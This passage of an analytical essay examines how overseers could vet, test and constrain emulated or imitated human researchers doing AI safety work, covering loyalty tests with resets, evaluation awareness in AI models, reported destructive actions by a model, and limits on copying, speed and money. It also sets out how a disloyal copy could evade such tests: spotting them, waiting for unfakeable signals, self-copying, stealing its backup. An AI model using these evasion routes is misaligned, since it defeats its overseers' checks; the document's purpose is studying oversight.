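The overseers mainly care about the danger among people who pass, because they will copy one of them. If b is the share of dangerous people in the pool, s is the share of those whom the test catches, and f is the share of harmless people who fail, then

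risk after passing = b(1 − s) ÷ [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

With the low threshold, this is 4 out of 155, or 2.6%, compared with 10% before the test. With the high threshold, it is 16 out of 195, or 8.2%, so the test hardly helps.

False alarms make the polygraph impractical for a laboratory that has to keep most of its staff. They do much less harm here, because the overseers need only one person and would still have 151 to choose from after turning away 29 trustworthy people. The overseers could lower the threshold even further. If the readings follow bell curves, an assumption that closely reproduces the Council's figures, a threshold that catches 99% of the dangerous candidates would also reject about 70% of the harmless ones. Roughly 55 people would pass, and each would have about a 0.4% chance of being dangerous. This would be very unfair to the harmless people rejected, who may resent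 it and might have to live with a damaged reputation if the results became public.

These calculations depend on the assumed accuracy of the test. A polygraph might reveal that someone is hiding a plan, but a person with a dormant liking for power has no plan to hide. The test may be no better than chance at identifying such people, in which case the risk after passing would still be 10% however low the overseers set the threshold. Choosing only people with exceptionally clean results could increase the risk if some of them had learned how to produce those results. If each candidate takes several tests, the overseers can't just multiply the error rates, because someone who deceives one interviewer will probably deceive another.

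Vetting is worth doing on these numbers, but even if it cut the risk from 10% to 2.6%, the remaining risk would be serious in a person whom the overseers planned to run a thousand times. They would have to reduce it further by testing the copy repeatedly and limiting what it can do.

### Who decides

Overseers choosing whom to copy would be tempted to pick someone who was loyal to them or shared their opinions, which is a reason to let others choose, even though the overseers will have to manage the copy. Bunn and Sagan warn managers about the halo effect, in which people assume that a colleague they like is also trustworthy. AI safety is a small field, so most qualified selectors would have old friendships or quarrels with the candidates. Panels chosen by lot, as at Basel, would make it harder for one faction to control the result, but they wouldn't help much if the whole field had the same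 blind spots.

Selectors also have to consider how the choice will look to everyone else. Indira Gandhi's government had sent troops against Sikh separatists a few months before her death, and some officials proposed moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused because she could not claim to be secular while removing people from her own house over their religion. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders shouldn't overrule security professionals for personal or political reasons. But she had a point. Almost all of those bodyguards must have been harmless, and a government that treats a whole religion as suspect gives its members a reason to turn against it. Overseers choosing a researcher would face a similar choice between the person who seemed safest and one whom the public would accept.

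Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, raised this difficulty in an online exchange with Cole Wyeth, who had proposed emulating people through imitation learning. Dai feared that uploads controlling the resources of whole galaxies might do terrible things with them, or waste them because of a philosophical mistake. Wyeth didn't see why his plan would be ruined if some uploads failed to work out what they ought to want, since many people already fail to. At worst, he thought, the overseers would have to choose the first few batches of uploads for philosophical competence, so that no early misconception became permanent.

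Dai accepted that this would relieve his worry but expected it to cause others. People who are good at philosophy are unrepresentative of humanity. They are much more likely to be atheists, for example, so a first batch chosen this way would contain far too many of them. Many people would then oppose the project because the copies didn't share their views.

How much this matters depends on the copies' work. If they only checked proofs, their religion would be irrelevant. But safety researchers may also have to decide what an AI system should do when people disagree, or whose interests it should count, and then the opinions of a few copies could shape everyone's future. Philosophical competence is also harder to judge than honesty, because philosophers don't agree on the answers. Selectors would tend to see it in candidates who shared their conclusions.

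A more representative group wouldn't necessarily be safer. If the overseers drew a thousand people at random from the world's population, the group would reflect humanity's beliefs well but also include people who were cruel or easily led, and hardly any who could do the research. As a compromise, copies of the selected researchers could do the technical work while a broader group of living people decided what the work was for. That would answer much of Dai's objection, provided the broader group could understand the copies' work.

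Dai would rather pause AI development, for decades if necessary, until people understand how to make reliable progress in philosophy, and then build an AI assistant that is exceptionally good at it. He considers uploading carefully selected people a somewhat acceptable alternative if someone can solve the political problems, but finds it a lot scarier. One reason is that power corrupts. Another is that selfishness might be correct, or might be where most people's values end up after enough reflection. In that case, choosing better philosophers wouldn't help, because they might reason their way to selfishness sooner than other people.

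Wyeth agrees that uploads could do terrible things but thinks that carefully selecting the first batches and governing the emulated society well could prevent this. He concedes that humanity's record is poor, since countries with laws against animal cruelty also have factory farms. Surveillance might be easier in an emulated society, but the possible harm would be much larger. He is less troubled by wasting 10% or 20% of the universe's potential, partly because he doesn't believe there are correct values to fall short of. His priority is to stop advanced AI from killing everyone, and he doubts that governments could keep up a very long pause while computing power gets cheaper. A somewhat unrepresentative group of uploads is an acceptable risk to someone who expects AI to kill everyone without emulations, but an unnecessary one to someone who thinks a long pause is possible.

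Dai also asked why the first uploads would upload anyone else once they had power. Wyeth replied that he couldn't guarantee a place for himself, but that if he had one, he would not take over the world and would try to upload many rationalists next (members of an online community interested in reasoning and AI). He may well mean it, but an honest person who later changed would have given the same answer. If the first copies chose the second batch, as Wyeth would, they would probably choose people like themselves, and each batch would be less representative than the one before. The overseers would have to prevent the copies from making later choices, even though the copies might by then know more than anyone about what makes a good candidate.

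## Testing a copy before it is put to work

Overseers with a saved state of an emulated researcher can repeatedly test its honesty by surprise. They can start a run, give it a chance to cheat, delete it, and start another that knows nothing of the first. An employer can surprise a new recruit this way only once, because the recruit then expects such tests, and a second one measures wariness as much as honesty. Overseers can also change one detail of the situation to see whether the run behaves differently, or stop it in the middle of a decision and examine the software.

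In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) proposed testing the loyalties of copies through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation software. Since every copy begins with the same motives, what testers learned from some would apply to the others, at least at first. Shulman expected experience to change the copies later, so he combined the tests with deleting the copies after a limited time.

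Carl Shulman's "Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms" discusses groups of emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim, and notes that overseers could use such groups to enforce a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent. A copy that passed every test of loyalty to its overseers might also help one of them seize power. At least one staged situation should therefore have an overseer ask for such help, and the copy should pass only if it refuses.

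### Is the copy the same person?

What the overseers learned from vetting the living researcher applies to the copy only if the copy resembles the researcher in the ways that matter. They therefore have to test that resemblance before they test the copy's loyalty.

In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, Thiergart asked whether a copy that resembles a human in both structure and behaviour must be the same kind of thing. She wasn't sure, but she thought a copied structure would at least let people draw on what they know about brains and living humans. A model trained to imitate humans resembles them only in behaviour. Another participant suggested checking whether a copy's responses have the same causes as they would in a biological brain. He guessed that they would, because the simplest way to fake many features of a thing is to be that thing, a principle he credited to the philosopher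 Daniel Dennett.

Learned imitations of real people haven't borne this out so far. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each participant's answers to over 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other matters. In 19 new studies, they then put the same fresh questions to the participants and to their "digital twins". They also tried giving the model less information:

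| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, but a model given no information about the person did almost as well, because people tend to answer alike. The correlation is more informative because it measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins that do the same. Giving the twins 500 of the person's answers improved the correlation, but it remained weak.

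An imitation may also be closer to average than the person it copies, which is a particularly serious problem for overseers who have looked for an exceptional person. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's social-media posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The models imitated people near the middle of a trait better than people at the extremes, whose twins often gave answers close to the average. Adding more posts didn't reliably help. The models were old ones, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and a researcher's papers and correspondence might be better material than Facebook posts. But if newer imitations have the same tendency, an imitation of an unusually honest researcher could be only about as honest as anyone else.

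*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) accepts that every digital twin loses something of the original, and aims for behaviour that a similar person might have shown. That is good enough for market research, but not for an emulated safety researcher, because the overseers vetted one particular person and not others like them.

To tell a faithful copy from a plausible one, the overseers would need to record, before the scan, how the researcher responds to situations that appear nowhere in the training records. Over several weeks the researcher might receive an accidental overpayment, a confession from a junior colleague, and a rival's unpublished results sent to the wrong address. The overseers would lock the record away and later put the copy through the same events. They would also run the test on a general model given only the researcher's age, job and nationality. If the copy matched the researcher's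 responses no better than the general model did, it would have captured very little of the person.

The original should face some of these situations twice, because people don't match themselves perfectly. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier study in which twins were 72% accurate, which was 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. People therefore matched themselves about

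0.72 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 82%

of the way, and it would be unreasonable to demand more from a copy.

The copy and the original could respond the same way for different reasons. If the original returned the overpayment because a colleague would have been blamed for it, the overseers could run the event again with no colleague involved. They could also run physical versions of this test on an emulation. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* explains that it is hard to determine a model of a brain from recordings of its undisturbed activity, so researchers need to disturb the brain and measure what changes. Overseers could record how the original behaves after a night without sleep, then simulate the same night for the copy.

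### Errors that take time to appear

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose measuring an emulation's fidelity by comparing its performance with the original's across many skills. They point out that if the software tracing a brain scan misses connections between cells, the emulation could have missing or distorted memories. Errors too small to notice individually could also combine to have large effects.

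The hardest errors to catch may be in the rules by which the brain changes itself. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, most emulation work leaves these rules out. An emulation without them might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. One with slightly wrong rules would probably be recognisable as the same person but have altered learning, emotions and personality, like someone who had taken a drug for a long time. Such a copy could convince the original's oldest friends for an afternoon and still change into a different person within a month. Fidelity tests therefore need to run for at least weeks of subjective time.

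Nobody has passed a much easier version of this test. Carboncopies wrote in December 2025 that no one had a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. It is generating artificial brains whose structure it knows completely, so researchers can check whether their methods reconstruct those brains correctly. Zanichelli and colleagues expressly exclude the preservation of personality from their report.

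Even if a copy passes, the overseers can't compare its response to great power with the original's, because the original has never held such power and the locked record contains no such response. Linssen and Koene expect a model based on the real mechanism to cope better with new situations, but that helps only if the copy is an accurate emulation rather than a learned imitation.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

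Suppose the copy is faithful, and the overseers now test its loyalty by leaving a password where each run can find it. If the chance that a run misuses the password is p, and the runs are independent, then the chance that n runs in a row all behave well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

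If a copy's true failure rate were above about 0.1%, it would complete 3,000 test runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be far lower, or zero. But at 0.1%, a million later runs would contain about 1,000 failures, and overseers could reach a million runs if they started a new one for every small task.

More tests would tighten the limit, but they would be expensive. The 2026 memo estimates very roughly that an emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at up to five times human speed, far below the thousandfold speed-up in Salamon's example. At five times human speed, a test lasting one eight-hour working day for the emulation would take 1.6 hours and cost $32,000 to $128,000.

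| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in a million later runs | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | $3 million to $13 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $96 million to $384 million |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | $96 billion to $384 billion |

Learned imitations are much cheaper to test. Anthropic's automated researchers cost $4 an hour, and at that rate 3,000 eight-hour tests would cost $96,000. Overseers could therefore afford to test an imitation very thoroughly, though they would have less reason to expect its good behaviour to continue in new situations.

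The runs also have to be independent, which is difficult when they all start from one saved state. Without randomness, software does the same thing every time it gets the same inputs, so repeating a test exactly would teach the overseers nothing. Trivial changes to the test may not help much. If the overseers staged 30 situations 100 times each, and the copy always made the same choice in the same situation, they would have only 30 independent observations, and the highest plausible failure rate would be about 10%. For the same reason, the 1,000 failures might come in clusters, or even all on one afternoon, after the copies started work. An argument that persuaded one copy to break the rules would probably persuade every other copy that met it.

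If a copy fails, the overseers will want to correct it and try again. Shulman describes a similar process for education, in which testers try different methods on thousands or millions of copies and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. Using this process to select for loyalty would favour any copy that passed, including one that had only become better at recognising tests. The overseers should therefore hold back some test situations until they have finished making changes, and use them only once. If the copy fails those and they correct it again, they will need new ones.

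### Real power in small amounts, or pretend power in large ones

However many tests the overseers run, the statistics cover only situations like those tested. The overseers worry most about a situation in which the copy could take control and nobody could stop it. They can't include that situation in the tests, because if the copy failed, it would already have control.

The overseers could give the copy a little real power, such as a budget, a few assistants, or the authority to reject another researcher's design. Its conduct would then have real consequences, and they could increase its power in steps and watch for any decline. This would work well if people deteriorated gradually. But if conduct changed as abruptly as in Bendahan and colleagues' model, good conduct at one level of power would be no evidence of good conduct at the next. At some stage the overseers would also have to give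 the copy power they couldn't take back, and they could never test that step in advance.

Alternatively, the overseers could trick a run into believing it had a great deal of power, for example that it directed a laboratory or had found a way to copy itself onto computers outside their control. To test for a sincere takeover, they could forge evidence that they were about to release a catastrophically dangerous AI system, and see whether the run argued with them or tried to overrule them.

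The forgery would have to deceive an expert in testing AI systems, who might think faster than the people maintaining the illusion. The copy could ask for a calculation that only a very large computer could do, or ask an old friend about something neither of them had ever written down. A longer test would allow more chances for a mistake, but a test for slow corruption would have to last years. At the memo's fivefold speed, ten subjective years would take two calendar years and cost $350 million to $1.4 billion per run. At a thousandfold speed, the test would take less than four days, but the overseers would have to invent ten years of convincing events in that time.

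### Subjects that recognise a test

Someone who suspects a test has a reason to behave well whether or not they are loyal. If a disloyal copy recognises a share r of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, then only the remaining tests count:

highest plausible failure rate when it suspects nothing ≈ 3 ÷ [n × (1 − r)].

A copy that passes all 3,000 test runs could still have a failure rate of 0.2% if it recognised half of them as tests, or about 10% if it recognised 99% of them.

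AI models already recognise many tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly identified 12.5% of evaluations, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated too often for the results to be reliable.

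These models seem to behave differently when they recognise a test, though usually not by much. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally to suppress its awareness of being evaluated, which in some cases made it more likely to misbehave when tempted. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic as finding that doing the same to that model modestly increased some kinds of misconduct and otherwise had limited effects. Donnelly and colleagues also cite work on openly available models in which adding or removing remarks about evaluation changed their answers only slightly, if at all.

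The small effects shouldn't reassure overseers much. A model may behave better in tests simply because its training rewarded good behaviour in similar settings. A person with a secret ambition would behave better in tests deliberately, and a safety researcher would know which signs of a test to look for.

### Looking inside the software

Direct observation, the last of Shulman's three methods, might help if testers could detect the suspicion itself. Heidari and colleagues looked for it in six openly available models, and in each they found an internal signal that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversation. Given one of each, they could use the signal from the layer where it worked best to pick out the test question over 70% of the time. In at least 93.9% of their responses, the models gave no sign of knowing they were being tested. But test questions also differ from ordinary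 conversation in subject and style, so the signal could reflect those differences even if the model didn't suspect a test.

Donnelly and colleagues got round this problem by training a model to put a section sign in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and to leave any mention of evaluation out of its written reasoning. This gave them a record of when the model thought it was in a test. They then tried to predict the sign using three kinds of tool that read a model's internal activity, none of which was reliable. They had built the tools on the model before this training, so tools built on the final version might have done better. But the tests contained obvious clues, and it might be harder to detect when an emulated researcher has recognised a subtler test.

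Overseers might try to calibrate their instruments by telling some runs that they are in a test and others that they aren't, then recording the difference. Donnelly and colleagues tested several tools made in roughly this way, and those failed too, perhaps because being told about a test leaves a different trace from working it out.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that analysis of the model's internal activity indicated it was aware at the time that it was doing something wrong. A similar tool for brain emulations would be very useful against a copy that knew it was doing wrong, but much less useful against one that sincerely believed it was saving the world.

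### What a reset subject doesn't know

Resetting the subject after each test is the best answer to the problem of recognition, because the overseers can learn from earlier tests that the subject doesn't remember. After each run, they can ask whether it suspected anything and what gave the test away. They can then correct the mistake, reset the subject and try again, which has never been possible with a human subject. A disloyal run might lie about its suspicions, but the overseers could still remove many flaws over hundreds of attempts.

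But a copy can expect a test without remembering one. The original researcher presumably agreed to the tests before the scan, so every run would begin with that knowledge. It could also work out the odds. Suppose the overseers plan 3,000 tests and 1,000 real runs, and make the two impossible to tell apart. Any given run then has a 75% chance of being a test. If G is what a disloyal run would gain from a real opportunity, and L is what it would lose if the overseers caught it in a test, then misconduct is worthwhile only if

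0.25 × G > 0.75 × L,

or in other words if the gain is more than three times the loss.

Overseers could keep staging tests after the real work had begun, so that a copy could never be sure whether it was being tested. A disloyal copy might then behave well throughout. That would be useful, but its clean record would no longer be evidence of loyalty. The deterrent would also be weakest when the stakes were highest. A copy with a chance to control the most powerful AI system in the world, or one convinced that everybody would die unless it acted, might accept very poor odds of success. A copy that didn't mind being deleted, because its saved state would survive, would have little to lose.

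Copies of one person would also tend to reason alike, so they could arrive at the same plan without communicating. Each might decide to behave perfectly until it saw something that testers would find very hard to fake. The copies would then pass every test unless the overseers guessed what they were waiting for and managed to fake it.

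## Limiting numbers, speed, resources and working life

A disloyal copy that passes every test can still do only as much damage as its position allows. Overseers can limit how many copies run at once, how fast they think, what resources they control and how long each run lasts. All four limits slow research, some much more than others.

### One person or many

Suppose vetting and testing leave a 1% chance that any given candidate is disloyal, and the overseers want 1,000 researchers. If they make 1,000 copies of one person, there is a 1% chance that every copy is disloyal and a 99% chance that none is. If they copy 1,000 different people, the chance that at least one is disloyal is

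1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 99.996%.

But probably only about ten of the 1,000 would be disloyal, so the loyal ones would have an overwhelming majority.

The average number of disloyal researchers is ten either way, so the better choice depends on how many it takes to cause a disaster. Stealing a saved state might take only one, in which case the overseers should copy one person and accept the 1% risk. Slipping a hidden flaw into the design of the next AI system might require dozens of researchers to cooperate or keep quiet, and then 1,000 different people would be much safer. Overseers who worry about both could copy a few people many times each:

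| People copied | Copies of each | Chance that at least one person is disloyal | Chance that at least half the copies are disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | about 333 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6% | 1 in 41 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.996% | effectively zero |

Copying three people instead of one triples the chance that at least one is disloyal but makes a disloyal majority over 30 times less likely. The figure for ten people is too optimistic because it assumes that each person's loyalty is independent of everyone else's. If there is a 0.1% chance that a faction rigged the whole selection, or that the selectors missed the same weakness in everybody, the chance of a disloyal majority can't fall below about 0.1%, however many people the overseers copy. Copying three people already brings the chance close to that minimum.

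A mixed group might also split into camps. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects members of a clan to trust one another more than families or identical twins do today, and favouritism within clans to be a worse problem than nepotism is now. Ten clans of 100 could then behave more like ten people than like 1,000. But he also expects the best teams to combine different sources of information and styles of thinking, so a mixed group could make the research better as well as safer.

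Running fewer copies costs surprisingly little if the work is hard to divide. Suppose that a tenth of a research project consists of steps that have to follow one another and that the rest divides perfectly. Then, by a formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law,

gain from N copies = 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/N).

Ten copies finish the project 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 copies 9.2 times as fast, and 1,000 copies 9.9 times as fast. The overseers could delete 900 of the 1,000 copies and slow the work by less than 8%. If the project consisted of thousands of separate problems, the same cut would slow the work by 90%.

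### Speed and the overseer's night off

At a thousandfold speed-up, an ordinary weekend, from five o'clock on Friday to nine on Monday, lasts over seven years for the researcher. Slower copies would have less time to themselves but would also get less done in the four-year lead that Salamon used as her example:

| Speed-up | Ten-minute wait for an answer | Eight-hour absence | 64-hour weekend | Work in a four-year lead |
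|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 hours | 3.3 days | 27 days | 40 years |
| 100 | 17 hours | 33 days | 267 days | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 333 days | 7.3 years | 4,000 years |

A speed limit stops a copy from working out an elaborate plan between checks. It also gives up more benefit than the other three limits, because speed is much of the reason for copying anyone.

Pausing the copies whenever nobody is watching would be cheaper than slowing them down. If overseers work 40 hours a week and pause every run when they go home, a four-year lead at a thousandfold speed-up still gives

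4,000 × 40/168 ≈ 950 years,

which is more than twice as much as running at a hundredfold speed-up around the clock. It does nothing about the ten-minute coffee break, though, which lasts a week.

A stricter rule would pause a run at regular intervals until someone had reviewed its work. If t is the subjective time between reviews, s is the speed-up and r is how long a review takes, then

effective speed-up = t ÷ (t/s + r).

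At a thousandfold speed-up, a subjective week takes ten minutes. If overseers then spend an hour reviewing it, the effective speed-up is 144. Faster hardware would barely help, because the effective speed-up can never exceed the ratio of subjective time to review time, which is 168 here. An hour is also very little time to understand a week of advanced research, particularly if the researcher is trying to hide something. If the review takes eight hours, the effective speed-up drops to about 21, and the four-year lead yields 82 years of work even with reviewers working in shifts day and night. More reviewers could share the reading, but someone would still have to understand how the parts fit together.

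Overseers might do better to run many slow copies than a few fast ones. Hanson expects hardware costs to be roughly proportional to speed, so one copy at a thousandfold speed-up would cost about as much as 1,000 copies at human speed. The overseers would have the same amount of work to read either way, but the fast copy could get a week ahead of them in about ten minutes. It would make sense to use slow copies wherever the work divides easily, and to save fast ones for problems that need a long chain of reasoning.

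Differences in speed would also give some copies power over others. Hanson thinks that managers would run faster than the people they manage, that faster emulations would have higher status, and that strong central rulers would be easier to sustain because they could outpace everyone else. Those running a research project would be similarly tempted to speed up the copy that coordinated the rest. Running the coordinator at the same speed as its colleagues would make it a slower manager but would let them keep up with it.

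This limit may not be needed at first. The 2026 memo describes a fivefold speed as possible for early emulations. At that speed, an overseer's eight-hour night off would last 40 hours for an emulation.

### Computing, money and the right to start copies

Money matters because it can buy more copies. Shulman argued that people will keep copying emulations until a copy can earn no more than the rent on its computer. A researcher who could sell its own work and rent its own computers could copy itself without anyone's permission.

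This risk is more serious for imitations than for early emulations. At the rates in the study by Chen and colleagues, $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a human, an imitation that sold an hour's work at the human rate could pay for another 37 hours of itself. An early emulation running at five times human speed would do $750 worth of research in an hour but cost at least $20,000 to run, on the memo's estimate, so it could not support even one copy. Overseers should therefore keep imitations away from money from the beginning, while emulations would become dangerous in this way only as they got much cheaper.

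The right to start copies is more dangerous than money, because it undoes the other limits. If every copy could start one more each subjective day, a single researcher would become 1,024 in ten subjective days, or about 14 minutes of real time at a thousandfold speed-up. A copy whose run was about to end could also start a replacement and brief it on unfinished business. Researchers would have honest reasons for wanting this right, such as trying an idea two ways at once or asking a fresh mind for an opinion. The overseers could start extra copies on request, but the delay would be a nuisance.

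Overseers would also have to keep the saved states out of the copies' reach. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford a backup every five subjective minutes, and to live in fear of having one stolen. A disloyal researcher, however, could benefit from the theft of its own backup, since anyone with a suitable computer could run it outside the overseers' control.

Computing is harder to ration because safety research needs it. A researcher with no computing budget can't secretly train an AI system of its own, but it can't test a theory either. Fast copies would already have very few experiments for each year of thought, and if every experiment needed approval, they would again wait a week of their own time for a ten-minute decision. Overseers could let copies run small experiments freely and require approval for large ones, as many laboratories do with purchases. They would then have to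 track the total computing the copies used, because a hundred copies, each allowed 1% of the computing needed for a dangerous training run, could pool their shares to carry one out.

All these limits are easy to loosen, and a useful researcher will keep giving good reasons to loosen them. The presidents described earlier usually stayed in office by getting the rules changed, and a copy could get its limits loosened through a series of reasonable requests. One protection would be a waiting period of a calendar month before any increase took effect, which is about 82 subjective years at a thousandfold speed-up. With short runs, the copy that made the request would have stopped running long before the increase, so it would have less to gain from asking.

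### Why an emulated researcher's values would drift

The longer a run lasts, the more the researcher's values might drift. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists four things that commonly change what people care about: their physical condition, such as hunger; ageing; social pressure; and new information or arguments. The builders of a brain emulation could keep its simulated body well fed and perhaps stop it from ageing. They could hardly protect it from social pressure if its only company was other copies. It would also inevitably encounter new arguments, because finding them is the researcher's job.

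A computer can store an emulated researcher's saved state for millions of years without a single error and run it exactly as intended, but the running researcher will still learn things, and learning can alter values. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought rather than separate from the rest of the mind. Those intuitions and habits also change when someone learns to do a job better. The same could be true of learned imitations and other AI systems.

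Values also depend on concepts, which can shift. For example, a researcher may start with the goal of keeping AI systems from harming people. After thirty subjective years among copies, it might still describe that goal in exactly the same words, but count copies as people and regard the overseers as the ones doing the harm.

An emulated researcher whose values drift might well approve of the change. In a discussion of *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in*, one commenter claimed that people usually endorse the way their values change. Another attributed about 70% of this endorsement to tautology (people approve of the values they have now), 20% to self-justification, and only 10% to changes that their earlier selves would have welcomed. The percentages are guesses, but the objection is a good one, and it means a copy whose values have drifted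 is in a bad position to judge whether they have drifted too far.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest asking a less experienced version of the same mind instead. If it hears a fair summary of the older version's plans and is sure they break a rule it never wanted broken, something has probably gone wrong. Another warning sign is that copies reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they heard the arguments, even though they agree the order shouldn't matter. Consulting the less experienced version is a sensible check, but one biased against discoveries. Someone who hasn't followed years of reasoning may reject the conclusion just because it sounds strange, and an emulated safety researcher is supposed to find things nobody has thought of.

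If copies drift in different directions because of small accidents in their experience, a majority vote among many of them will cancel out most of the drift. A vote won't help if the same argument persuades them all. An institution that feared such arguments could forbid copies to study them, and Finnveden and colleagues describe an extreme version that stops philosophical progress altogether. That would be a serious drawback here, because deciding what an AI system should value is partly a philosophical problem.

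The faulty learning rules described earlier would cause further drift. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a hypothetical emulation that is just like a human for 30 seconds at a time but grows steadily more alien, because its builders used machine learning to fill in the parts of the brain they couldn't copy.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* predicts that even a good upload would diverge from the original person without countermeasures, because it would have to keep studying her to keep up with her goals. An emulation made with today's mapping methods would have no living original to study, so overseers could compare it only with the saved state.

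Hanson expects older emulations to lie less, commit fewer crimes and be more conscientious, as older people tend to. But he also expects minds to become inflexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones. If he is right, one continuous run couldn't produce 4,000 years of good research anyway. The overseers would need a succession of researchers and some way to hand over the work.

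### Resets and the problem of passing on knowledge

A reset removes any drift in an emulation's values by discarding the run in which it occurred. Resets could also increase output. Using a saved state from a moment of peak productivity, as Salamon suggested, the overseers could start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over for tasks of under an hour. Each copy would also be deleted before its values could change much.

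Hanson thinks short-lived copies would do most of the work in a world of emulations. They would start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close, and many of their tasks would take a subjective hour. He estimates that they would cut costs by a factor of two or three. But they would never learn from what they had done, which is a serious problem for research, though tolerable for routine work.

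An extreme version of the idea tries to avoid this problem by passing on knowledge in writing. The overseers find an ethical and brilliant scientist, a "Gandhi-Einstein", and run a copy of that person very fast, resetting it after every subjective hour. At the end of each hour, the copy can leave its successor only a virtual book or library. The successor keeps the original's character and can use everything learned so far.

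But the successor has to read the book, and the book keeps growing. Suppose a run lasts T hours, and reading up on each hour of earlier work takes c hours. The successors have less and less time for new work, and the total can never exceed

T ÷ c.

If it takes 36 seconds to read up on an hour's work, then c is 0.01, and one-hour runs can never add up to more than 100 hours of work. By the hundredth run, the researcher spends about 38 minutes of the hour reading. Runs of a working year, or 2,000 hours, raise the limit to 100 working years. To reach 4,000 years in one-year runs, the researcher would have to read up on each year's work in half an hour.

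Human scientists also have limited careers, but science continues because they specialise and write textbooks that leave out the dead ends, so nobody has to read everything. Emulated researchers could do both, with some runs only condensing what earlier runs had written. A limited working life still matters for problems that one mind has to hold all at once, which may include whether a whole design for an AI system is safe.

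The research organisation Ought has tried something similar with ordinary people. Its *Progress update* (2018) describes an app called Relay, in which participants take turns working on a problem, each with a strict time limit such as ten minutes. They can leave information for the next person in a shared document. People who have tried such relays complain that newcomers don't know where to start in a long document of someone else's notes, and that they spend whole turns tidying up. Copies of one person would find this easier because they would share vocabulary and habits and could guess what a half-finished sentence meant, but they would also be working on much harder problems.

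Shulman suggested another way to keep knowledge, by saving the researcher's state again after it has learned what the task requires and starting the next copies from there. The copies then remember the work instead of reading about it, but they also inherit whatever else has changed. Finnveden and colleagues would look for the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it the necessary skill, and then test the result thoroughly. This should work for learning a programming language, but it is less clear that anyone could separate ten years' insight into AI safety from the opinions about overseers that the researcher formed along the way. The overseers would also have to repeat the loyalty tests on each new saved state, which would be too expensive to do often for an emulation.

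Written notes are a slower way to pass knowledge to the next copy, but the overseers can read them. They need to, because a copy that had turned against them could use its notes to persuade its successors. A new copy would have good reason to take seriously a careful argument from an earlier copy of itself that the resets had to stop. A copy might also spread a plan across several sets of notes so that no single set looked suspicious. The overseers could allow only technical results in a fixed format, but the notes would then leave out the hunches and tentative worries that researchers usually share in conversation.

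### When resets reduce the risk

It seems obvious that 1,000 short runs would be safer than one long one, but that depends on how the risk changes with time. Suppose a loyal researcher has a 0.1% chance of turning against the overseers in each subjective year, no matter how long it has been working. Over 1,000 years, the chance that this happens at least once is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

The calculation is the same for one run of 1,000 years and for 1,000 independent runs of one year. If the risk per year is constant, resets don't lower the chance of a betrayal.

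They do lower it if the risk grows with time in power. Suppose instead that it starts at 0.001% in the first year and rises by 0.001 percentage points every year, reaching 1% in the thousandth. Or suppose that all the danger comes at the beginning, with a 0.5% risk in the first year, while power is new, and none afterwards. Then the results are:

| How the overseers divide 1,000 years | Constant risk | Rising risk | Risk only in the first year |
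|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 1,000 years | 63% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 10 runs of 100 years | 63% | 40% | 4.9% |
| 100 runs of 10 years | 63% | 5.4% | 39% |
| 1,000 runs of 1 year | 63% | 1.0% | 99% |

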